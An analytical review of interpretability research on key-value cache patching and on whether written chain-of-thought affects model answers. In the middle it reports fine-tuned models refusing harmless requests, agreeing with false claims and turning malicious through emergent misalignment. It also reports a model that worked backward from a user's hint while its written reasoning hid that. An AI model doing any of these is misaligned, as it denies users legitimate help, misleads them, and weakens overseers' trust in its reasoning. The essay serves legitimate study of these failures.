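Blocking attention leaves all the cache entries unchanged but stops chosen tokens from reading others. The researcher sets the match score of a blocked pair to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. Blocking attention to the status from the last token removes the direct route, while blocking it from the tokens in between removes the indirect route, in which those tokens read the status and pass on something based on it. Because the remaining weights must still sum to one, blocking increases the head's attention to other tokens, which can have effects of its own.

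### A changed field that the model ignores

In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Bojie Li compared these edits on customer-service prompts. In the main example, a line near the top gives the user's account role as verified admin. A later rule allows refunds for verified admins but requires the model to escalate requests from suspended users. About thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools and a refund request follow, bringing the prompt to roughly 958 tokens. Li then changed the role to suspended user, which made escalation the correct action.

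Li's measure, *recovery*, has the same form as restoration in activation patching. A recovery of 0 means the model's decision is the same as it was with the old cache, and 1 means it is the same as it would be with the new prompt. There are four combinations of old and new entries.

| Entry for the role | Entries after it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0 by definition |
| New | Old | −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B |
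| Old | New | 0.98 to 1.02 in three models |
| New | New | 1 |

The full recovery in the last row, which Li presents as a finding, follows from the architecture, because recomputing everything after the role recreates the cache of the new prompt. The evidence comes from the two middle rows, which show that the model acts on the later entries when they conflict with the role.

The role comes before the rule in this prompt, so the model cached the role's entry before processing the rule, and that entry can't contain the decision. The last token could have attended to both the role and the rule and combined them, but it evidently relied on entries in which an earlier token had already combined them.

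Li says a changed field directly contributes less than 1% of the decision, which is too low as a general figure. Recovery from changing only the field was 0.137 in Mistral-7B, and 0.25 to 0.63 when the question merely asked for an attribute stated in the prompt. In a related experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, recovery was 0.55. Li says this result reproduces the effect seen in smaller models, but more than half of the change came from the field's own entry.

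### What the later entries contain

A few tokens account for much of the effect. Replacing the eight most influential later cache entries produced a recovery of 0.74 to 0.79 in two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random entries. The contrast was smaller in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where replacing eight random entries produced a recovery of about 0.5.

In a representative prompt, the influential tokens included the punctuation at the end of the rule and parts of the instruction on how to format the reply, which comes just before the answer. A cached decision is much more surprising if it formed at the end of the rule than if it formed a few tokens before the answer, but Li's averages don't separate the two cases.

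To test whether the later entries hold a decision or just a copy of the role, Li kept the user's role fixed and changed the word in the rule that names the role to escalate. If the user is a verified admin, a rule about verified admins calls for escalation, but a rule about suspended users doesn't. Transplanting the entries after the changed word reversed the decision almost completely, while transplanting the entry for the changed word had no effect.

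This rules out a copy of the user's role, which was the same in both prompts, but not a copy of the word in the rule, which the model could compare with the role at the last token. Li's experiment with a single direction in the residual stream is more informative here. Two of the four combinations of role and rule call for escalation, and each role and each version of the rule appears once among those two and once among the other two. The difference between the two groups' average activations therefore can't represent the role alone or the rule alone.

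Transferring only the activation's component along that direction, at one token in Llama-3.1-8B, gave a recovery of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. So something close to the decision is present at that token and influences the answer. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B (0.10) and Mistral-7B (0.07) and almost absent in Qwen3-8B. These tests used only 12 prompts.

Li also argues that the model forms the decision well before the last token uses it. A probe could read the decision at a later token after 31–39% of the layers, whereas the logit lens at the last token settled only after 73–77%. But these two measurements use different readouts. In the code tasks of Chen, Guo and colleagues, a probe succeeded earlier than a more demanding readout at the same position, by 38% of the model's depth, so the choice of readouts could explain much of Li's gap too.

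The evidence on how the last token reads the decision is more direct. Patching the outputs of twelve late attention heads at that token gave a recovery of 0.72 to 0.82 in four model families, while patching twelve random heads had almost no effect. Many components in the middle layers seem to write the decision into the cache, and a small group of heads retrieves it.

### Appended corrections and written reasoning

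Recomputing the rest of a long prompt is slow, so Li looked for faster ways to make the model act on a changed field. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on eight tasks when it answers without written reasoning.

| Edit | Score for the correct decision | Share of the prompt recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0% |
| Replace the field's entry | 0.00 | 0.6% |
| Recompute the 15% of tokens with the largest changes in keys and values | 0.13 | 14.5% |
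| Append a correction | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| Replace the field's entry and append a correction | 1.00 | 12.6% |
| Move the field to the end of the prompt | 1.00 | 5.2% |
| Recompute everything | 1.00 | 100% |

The third row shows that the cache entries that change most when the field changes are mostly not the ones that determine the decision, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

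The appended correction is a line stating that the role has just changed and that the new value overrides any earlier one. The model processes this line after the rule, so the line's cache entries can combine the new role with the rule, and the last token can read the result. The old entries remain in the cache. The correction only has to outweigh the old conclusion, though Li describes it as overwriting that conclusion.

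Just restating the new value worked as well as announcing an override. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the score to 0.81. In one realistic case, where the changed field was deep inside a long retail policy, the model needed both the correction and a new entry for the field.

Replacing only the field's cache entry works if the model reasons in writing before it answers. With the same edit, Qwen3-8B scored 0.00 without written reasoning and 1.00 with it. The model computes new queries for every reasoning token, so each token can attend to the updated role, and the cache entries for these tokens then contain conclusions based on the new value. One recorded reply used 926 reasoning tokens after the edit, compared with 249 when the model had processed the new prompt from the start. The edit reduced computation on the prompt, but the longer reply offset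 part of that reduction.

Editing the cache entry doesn't work equally well in every model. In a test with facts about a user, the edited entry was enough for 92% of decisions in Qwen3-1.7B and 98–100% in three larger Qwen3 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an appended correction worked significantly better than the edit.

Engineering results also suggest that outdated later entries cause errors on ordinary tasks. *PatchKV* (2026) describes a system that repairs selected cache entries after part of a context changes. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the system's answers scored 6.85 to 88.99 F1 points (out of 100) higher than those produced by reusing the old entries unchanged. Some of the context changes replaced earlier text with a summary, so the old entries could be wrong in many ways besides containing an outdated conclusion.

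### Statements that a later sentence corrects

The model errors in Li's experiments arise because the researcher edits the cache. An ordinary prompt can also leave an outdated value in the cache if it states something and then corrects it. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested nine models on 200 such prompts, built from ten templates. A typical prompt gives the meeting day as Thursday, corrects it to Monday, and then continues "To confirm, the meeting is on".

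In the control prompt, the first sentence says that the dinner is on Thursday, so the model sees the same day but no error about the meeting. Ding measured how much the false statement raises the score of the old value compared with the control:

$$R = \left[\log \frac{p(\text{Thursday})}{p(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{corrected}} - \left[\log \frac{p(\text{Thursday})}{p(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{control}}$$

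$R$ was between 0.56 and 2.26 nats in eight models. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was −2.23, so the correction pushed that model away from the old value.

Ding writes that the eight models still prefer the corrected value, but these numbers don't establish that. Llama-3.1-70B's pull of 1.88 nats multiplies the odds of "Thursday" by about 6.6. If the odds in the control were 1 to 100, they would become about 1 to 15, and the model would still answer "Monday" nearly every time. The old value has too much influence, but it may not override the answer.

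To find the route, Ding blocked attention to the old statement. The table gives the share of the pull that remained.

| Model | Pull (nats) | Answer position can't read the old statement | Later positions can't read the old statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | 2.08 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
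| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | −3.02 | 2.90 |

Ding describes the last column as blocking all later positions, but the answer position must still have had access to the statement. If every later position had been blocked, the pull would be exactly zero in every model.

Ding concludes that the old value reaches the answer through later positions in six models, and that the answer position reads it directly in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The six apparently include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which shows no pull towards the old value, so the evidence for an indirect route comes from the other five. In those five, the pull grew when the answer position couldn't read the old statement. Reading it directly may help these models treat the correction as replacing it.

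Of the three models grouped under direct reading, only Qwen2.5-7B is a clear case. Blocking the direct route removes most of the pull, and blocking the later positions has little effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, blocking the direct route removes about half of the pull, but blocking the later positions removes all of it, so the old value seems to need both routes. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B point to direct reading, but they are unstable because they are shares of a very small pull.

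Ding tested whether labelling the old statement as a mistake before the model reads it changes the statement's cached entries enough to remove the pull. Ding took the statement's activations from a prompt in which the word "Mistake" came first and put them into the normal prompt. In the eight models with a positive pull, 72–108% of the pull remained, contradicting the prediction Ding had recorded in advance.

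In one case from the same paper, the model clearly does rely on an old entry. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. The word "ran" rules this out, but the model has already computed the entries for "the deer" and can't revise them. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat the noun in a new, similar sentence as a grammatical object.

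Ding replaced the entries for "the deer" with ones from a version of the sentence in which a comma after "hunted" prevents the misreading. This removed about 63% of the effect on average across nine models, and almost all of it in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the entries for the rest of the sentence left the effect in place. The contrast with Li's account roles, where the refund decision exists only in entries after the rule, suggests that a model reads an old entry directly when that entry already contains the needed information.

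### Behaviours that travel with the cache

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged caches between two versions of a model rather than between two prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks each, mostly with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The base model and its fine-tuned version then processed the same prompt, and one generated the reply using the other's cache.

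Loos and Eberle swapped key-value caches between the base and fine-tuned models. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache tests whether that cache is enough to produce the trained behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour depends on it. They ran both swaps at three levels of coverage: every prompt token except the last, the whole prompt, and the prompt plus the reply as it is generated.

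The tasks fall into three classes. Conventions are habits such as always answering in German, writing in lower case or refusing harmless requests. Dispositions include agreeing with false claims about geography. They also include *emergent misalignment*, in which training on bad advice in one area, such as medicine, makes a model malicious more generally. Capabilities include extracting records in a fixed format and converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation. The table summarises the results.

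| | Fine-tuned model depends on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't depend on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is enough for the base model** | German, refusal, lower case, step-by-step answers (Qwen models), emergent misalignment, agreement with false claims | Step-by-step answers (Llama) |
| **Cache is not enough for the base model** | Emergent misalignment, if the patch leaves out the last prompt token (Qwen models) | Record extraction, parsing of requests, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

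The cache transfers most conventions and dispositions but few capabilities, which depend mainly on the weights that generate the reply. The base model can presumably write German already, so the cache only has to make it do so. The base model probably can't convert Georgian spelling reliably, and changing the context doesn't give it that ability.

The categories are broad. "Enough" includes lower-case writing in Qwen2.5-7B, which reached only about 48%, and emergent misalignment in the same model after training on bad medical advice. A language model judge rated 4.8% of the base model's replies as malicious when the transplanted cache also covered the reply, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model. The capabilities do suffer when the base model's cache covers the reply as well as the prompt. In the parsing task, 17% to 41% of replies then collapsed into repetition.

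Loos and Eberle also extended the transplanted part of the cache one token at a time. The model's predictions changed abruptly at a few tokens, mainly in the system prompt and the fixed template that marks where a message begins or ends. For dispositions, the last prompt token had a particularly large effect. In Qwen3.5-4B, which had no system prompt, transplanting everything up to the end of the user's message barely changed the predictions for conventions and dispositions. Nearly all of the change came from the nine template tokens that follow.

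These tokens are the same in every training example, which could make them a convenient place for fine-tuning to store a general instruction. They also come after the user's message in Qwen3.5-4B, so they can contain conclusions about it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between a fixed instruction and a conclusion about the particular message.

How strongly a model depends on its cache varies with the training method. Qwen2.5-7B trained with LoRA at the standard learning rate of $10^{-5}$ stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache. With LoRA at $10^{-4}$, it still answered in German in 64% of replies, and at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ in 86%. When all the weights were trained at $10^{-5}$, the rate was 60–62%.

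Agreement with false claims changed in the same way. With the base model's cache for the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B endorsed 9–24% of the claims after LoRA training but 45–80% after full fine-tuning. The main table therefore covers one training recipe, narrow tasks, and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

### Adding vectors to the cache

Researchers can also change cached entries without a donor prompt. Belitsky and colleagues call this *cache steering*. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used it to make small models reason step by step. They ran each model on pairs of prompts whose worked examples either included the reasoning or gave only the answer. The average differences in keys and values, $S^k$ and $S^v$, became steering vectors for each layer:

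$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

The coefficients $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength of the edit. The edit takes place once, at a single token near the end of the prompt, and every generated token can then attend to the altered cache entry. Ordinary activation steering usually adds a vector at each new token, so its effects can build up over a long reply.

All six models improved on ARC-Challenge, by 0.9 to 5.0 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The paper doesn't measure whether steering corrects shortcut answers.

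Successful steering doesn't show how a model normally produces a behaviour. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers only the cached values and states that no text can produce the resulting cache. The steered model is therefore in a state it never reaches on a real prompt. The paper also found that, in the two models tested, steering the middle third of the layers worked as well as steering all of them.

Replacing keys and values separately can show whether an effect comes from redirecting attention or from changing what a head copies. After their edit changed Qwen3-4B's choice from 17 to 15, Huang and Liu replaced selected cached keys or values and traced part of the edit's effect on the second digit to the cache. *SCIT* (2026) examines models that reason in vectors instead of words. In one test, replacing late cached values produced the intended answer in 75% of cases at one step and 100% at the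 next, while replacing keys never did.

### What this means for shortcut answers

No published experiment appears to edit the cache while an ordinary model is making a heuristic error like the car-wash answer or giving in to a user's opinion. Huang and Liu's experiment on number choices uses a similar method, but every number is a valid answer. The experiment on agreement with false claims is the closest in subject, but its researchers fine-tuned the model to agree.

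Existing studies show that a transformer can settle much of a decision before the last token, which makes layer-by-layer readouts harder to interpret. Suppose the tokens after "50 metres away" already contain the conclusion that the trip is short enough to walk. A logit lens at the last position would then show "walk" from the layer where an attention head reads that conclusion, with no earlier lead for "drive". It would show much the same thing if the model had never inferred that the car must be there. Only an experiment on the earlier tokens could distinguish these cases.

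These experiments don't show that shortcut answers come from outdated cache entries. In Li's prompts, the stored decision was correct when the model formed it and became wrong only because Li changed the role afterwards. A model that recommends walking to the car wash has had the distance and the errand in its prompt from the start, so nothing in its cache is out of date. Ding's corrections are closer to ordinary use, but they measure how an old value influences a simple lookup, where the model doesn't have to infer an unstated requirement.

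To test how the model uses the distance, researchers could take cached entries from a version of the question in which the car wash is five kilometres away and put them into the 50-metre version. If replacing the entries for the distance changed "walk" to "drive", the last token would be reading the number directly. If the answer changed only when they replaced the entries for later tokens, the model would have computed whether the trip was short enough to walk before it reached the end of the question.

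A similar exchange could explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, which used the constraint when the prompt stated it but didn't respond to a patch at the last prompt token. The donor would be a prompt with an irrelevant clause of the same length in place of the constraint. One run would replace the constraint's own cache entries, and another would replace only the entries after it. Comparing the two would show which entries the model uses as it writes its reply.

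## Whether written reasoning changes the shortcut answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each token of this text adds keys and values to the cache, and the model can use them along with the prompt's when it answers. The reasoning could therefore correct a shortcut answer such as "walk", or it could leave the answer unchanged and only add reasons for it.

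### What the added text can do

The prompt's cached keys and values are fixed before the model starts writing, so the reasoning can affect the answer only by adding its own value vectors or by drawing attention weight away from the prompt.

Writing also helps a model overcome a limit on depth. In a single pass, a result that the model computes in layer 30 can't reach layer 5. Once the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the network at the first layer. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of converting the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal. A model may not be able to do this in one pass, but it can work through the steps, write down 419,430 and refer to it later.

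In the car-wash question, the car has to be at the car wash. Stating this kind of requirement in the prompt raised several models' scores on CORE-100, and a model might benefit in the same way from writing the requirement itself. But the model has to write it before committing to an answer, and the written requirement has to have enough influence on the computation at the answer position.

Written reasoning can also reinforce the shortcut answer. If the model begins by writing that 50 metres is a very short walk, it adds entries that favour walking, and every later token can attend to them. Alternatively, the prompt's own entries may favour "walk" so strongly that nothing the model is likely to write will outweigh them. The reply would look much the same in both cases.

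Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning matters. In Li's experiments, replacing only the cache entry for an account role changed Qwen3-8B's decision when the model reasoned in writing but not when it answered directly.

### Patches on the reasoning text

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. When made to skip the reasoning, these models lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on MATH-500, and the full R1 lost about 5.

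To test how the answer depends on the text, they paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" with the same question about a hexagon. They edited the two replies to the same length and ended the reasoning in both with the same phrase, which states the answer. Then they copied the residual stream at one token from one run into the other. Patching the token that states the answer within the reasoning closed up to about half of the gap in the logit difference.

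Zhang and colleagues overstate the effect when they call this highly effective in flipping the answer. If one run favours "5" by as much as the other favours "6", closing half of the gap produces only a tie. The result also concerns only the last step, in which the model copies a conclusion it has already written. The model would copy that conclusion in the same way if a shortcut had determined it.

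The patch loses its effect in the middle layers. At about the same depth, patches at the tokens just before the final answer begin to have an effect, so heads in these layers probably move the written conclusion to the answer position. The ten heads that attend most to the reasoning are also mainly in the middle layers (layers 8 to 16 in the Llama-based model). But the researchers picked these heads by attention weight and did not patch them individually, so nobody has shown that these heads move the conclusion.

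In an algebra problem from the same paper, a model's own text may have misled it. The correct answer was $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped the constant after writing "C is 0". At that point, one middle-layer head attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0, which was true but about a different term. This attention pattern comes from a single case and only suggests where the mistake came from.

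### Copying reasoning into a direct answer

Another approach is to copy activations from a run with reasoning into a run without it. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short arithmetic word problems. The model solved 21 of the problems when the example in its prompt included reasoning, and 10 when the example gave only the answer.

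The method has four steps:

1. Save every head's output at every token of the written reasoning.
2. Copy these outputs, one at a time, into the direct-answer run, at the position after "The answer is".
3. Group the reasoning tokens by part of speech and, for each group, pick the three heads whose outputs bring the prediction closest to that of the reasoning run.
4. Patch all of the selected heads together.

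Patching single heads had little effect. Patching them jointly reduced the distance between the two runs' predictions from 0.387 to 0.242, where the maximum possible distance is about 0.69. Another version selected heads using the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival, and the joint patch recovered 18% of the difference in that lead. Neither measure counts how many wrong answers became right.

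Most of the effect had little to do with the particular problem. When Dura and colleagues used reasoning from a different, randomly chosen problem, the distance still fell to 0.259, preserving 88% of the original improvement. They see this as a sign of reusable support for reasoning, but it could equally be something simpler, such as the expected answer format. Random activations did not reproduce the improvement, so the effect isn't just a response to the activations being disturbed.

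They also set the selected heads to zero. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Heads set to zero | With reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Selected by patching from reasoning | 0.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Selected by patching random activations | 12.5 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| Chosen at random | 37.5 | 15.6 | 34.4 |

Disabling the heads lowered the score from 65.6% to zero, but disabling heads selected with meaningless activations lowered it almost as much, with a difference of four problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers also disabled the heads at every token it wrote. Some replies then omitted "The answer is" or mixed in numbers from the example. The ablation damaged the writing, so it can't show that the answer depends on what the model wrote.

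Model size may affect whether such transfers work. In *How does chain of thought think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) ran models on school mathematics problems and moved a small set of features from runs with reasoning into runs without it. This raised the log-probability of the answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M.

### Removing one step at a time

The main evidence that models ignore their reasoning comes from behavioural tests. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, had 16 models reason in steps, then gave each model the question again with one step of its reasoning removed. *Necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of steps that produce the same answer when the model sees only the question and that step. The table gives both as percentages for labelling film reviews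 and for school mathematics.

| Model | Reviews, necessity | Reviews, sufficiency | Mathematics, necessity | Mathematics, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning with low necessity "decorative" if it also fails to improve accuracy. The low figures are believable, but they don't show that the original answer didn't depend on the written reasoning. The second prompt still contains the whole review, which GPT-5.4 can label without help. The remaining steps may also repeat the missing one.

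The paper's argument against repetition is mistaken. Basu and Chakraborty argue that if a model has $k$ separate routes to the answer, necessity is at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But that inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough for a necessity of zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

The high figures for o4-mini are harder to believe. A model guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match its earlier answer about half the time. o4-mini matched only 1.6% of the time, which suggests that it often returned no readable label, and the scoring would probably count that as a changed answer. The result for Kimi-K2.5 has a similar problem. It scored 3% on reviews when asked for only the label, whereas guessing would give about 50%, so the score can't be explained by inability alone, as the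 researchers do when they conclude that the model can't do the task without reasoning.

The program that extracted answers from the replies in a news-classification task had already caused one large error. When Basu and Chakraborty fixed it, Claude's measured necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

They also shuffled the sentences of the reasoning in three open-weight models and compared the answer token's attention to the original and shuffled text. A large gap suggests that attention depends on the text's meaning as well as its position. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the gap was 7 to 19 percentage points on four tasks and 3 points on medical questions, which is evidence that the model reads its reasoning. The gaps were 5 to 15 points in Qwen3-8B and 0 to 6 points in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Like other attention measurements, these don't show whether changing the text would change the answer.

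### An early answer and a settled answer

Basu and Chakraborty applied the logit lens to the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model on 15 mathematics problems. The leading token stopped changing at layer 7 of 28, and they concluded that the model's answer is determined early.

"Early" here refers to depth in the network, not to a time before the reasoning. When the model produces its answer token, the whole text is already in the cache. Heads in the first seven layers can copy from it, so an answer that appears at layer 7 could be copied from the last line of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' patching experiments also suggest that, in their comparison task, the written conclusion reaches the answer position only in the middle layers.

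Other experiments examined models before they began writing, and the results conflict. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026), whose probes could read models' decisions from activations before the first word of reasoning. In experiments with controlled arithmetic problems, however, the models had no answer at the end of the prompt and computed partial results as they wrote.

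Written reasoning could still change the answer even when a probe on the prompt, before the reasoning begins, predicts the final answer well. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the reasoning could change the answer on the other one prompt in ten, and those could be exactly the prompts where the shortcut was wrong.

Let $y_0$ be the model's answer when it must answer immediately after the prompt, and $y(r)$ its answer after reasoning text $r$. An early probe can be accurate if $y(r) = y_0$ for most of the texts the model writes. The answer is settled only if $y(r) = y_0$ also holds for texts that support a different answer.

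For the car-wash question, researchers could insert "the car has to be at the car wash" at different points in a reply that is heading towards "walk". If the sentence changed the answer near the start but not near the end, the answer would have become settled somewhere in between. If it changed the answer at every point, the answer would never have been settled, and the model would just not have written the sentence that could change it.

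Reasoning might also introduce a shortcut answer. That could be why GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving before it wrote anything but usually recommended walking in its full replies, though those tests used different prompts. Comparing $y_0$ and $y(r)$ on the same prompts would show how often written reasoning makes an answer worse.

### Working backwards from a hint

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer even when the cue produced that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's 2025 research on attribution graphs. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem that was too hard for it and a hint that the answer was 4. The problem's last step multiplies a cosine by 5.

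The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the result was therefore 4. According to the attribution graph, it had worked backward from the answer in the user's hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

The final "4" may well depend on the written "0.8" here. If someone changed that number to 0.6, the model might answer 3. A test that edits the reasoning would then show that the model uses its text, even though the text did not make the answer any less dependent on the hint. The graph shows that this can happen but not how often, because it covers a single prompt. The researchers followed it up with a prompting experiment.

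Larger behavioural studies suggest that it isn't rare for a cue to influence a model's answer even when the model writes out its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern on new questions, that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When another group put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

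These acknowledgement rates don't measure whether the reasoning affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text can leave out a hint and still describe part of the real computation, since any short text must omit most of what happens in the network. In some models, more than half of the texts labelled unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. Their work also indicates that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the reasoning text, as one did in the trigonometry problem.

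Training offers one explanation for the omission. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that mentioning a hint is not an intermediate result. Training that rewards correct answers encourages the model to write down the decimal value of 66666, but does not similarly encourage it to write that the user suggested 4.

### An instruction to answer in one word

An informal experiment posted on an online forum suggests that an instruction alone can move a small model towards a wrong answer. After a series of factual questions, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat correctly named the capital of the United States when the system prompt asked it to think step by step, but favoured "New York" when the prompt asked for a one-word answer. Nearly all of the evidence comes from this model, with similar plots from Qwen3-0.6B.

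In the logit lens, the step-by-step and one-word runs separated at about layers 13 and 14 of 24. One late head that favoured "Washington" attended to "capital" and "America", while another head that worked against that answer attended to "one" and "word" in the instruction. Copying the first head's output from the step-by-step run into the one-word run moved the answer towards "Washington". This is unsurprising, because such a late head's output may already contain the answer.

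A more specific patch almost always pushed the model further from "Washington". The author changed only the input that determines where the helpful head attends, using one earlier head's output at a time from the step-by-step run. The author concludes that the instruction puts the whole network into a "heuristic mode", which conflicts with any single signal from the step-by-step run.

That is one possible reading, but the mixed input may also be a state that never occurs on a real prompt. A near-uniform effect across almost all source heads could also come from a mistake in the baseline. Steering also worked in only one direction. Adding the average difference between the runs produced the error in the step-by-step prompt, but subtracting it from the one-word prompt didn't correct the error.

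The experiment provides little evidence about written reasoning itself. The step-by-step prompt gave the same lens readings and attention patterns as a prompt with no special instruction, so it didn't trigger a separate way of reasoning before the model began to write. The difference came from the one-word instruction. The model answered the question about the capital of Germany correctly under every instruction, so the effect depends on the question.

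### Differences in task and training

Written reasoning can help most when a model can't reach the answer in one pass through the network. GPT-5.4 can label a film review without writing anything first, so removing a sentence of its reasoning should rarely change the label. Written reasoning can help more with multi-step arithmetic.

Conflicting cues also seem to raise necessity. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 reviews with a single cue and 100 with opposing ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. With opposing cues, necessity rose from 8% to 28% in DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% in Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% in GPT-OSS-120B. The car-wash question also contains a conflict, which might make its answer more sensitive to the text. But the result may not carry over, because the car-wash question has one correct answer, while a mixed review has no clear label and a small change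 can easily alter how it is classified.

The patching studies show that activations from reasoning can influence an answer. None of them used prompts in which a cue favours a wrong answer, so they don't measure whether that influence is strong enough to override a shortcut.

The effect of training is less clear than Basu and Chakraborty claim. They attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and contrast DeepSeek-R1-32B with the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.2. But DeepSeek-R1-32B is a Qwen model trained on R1's written output with ordinary supervised learning. Their main counterexample, Grok-4's reasoning mode, is also inconclusive because xAI hasn't disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning for that mode. Basu and Chakraborty assume it didn't, based on the model's low necessity. Running the same questions on versions of one model saved before and after this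 kind of reinforcement learning would separate its effect from differences between model families.
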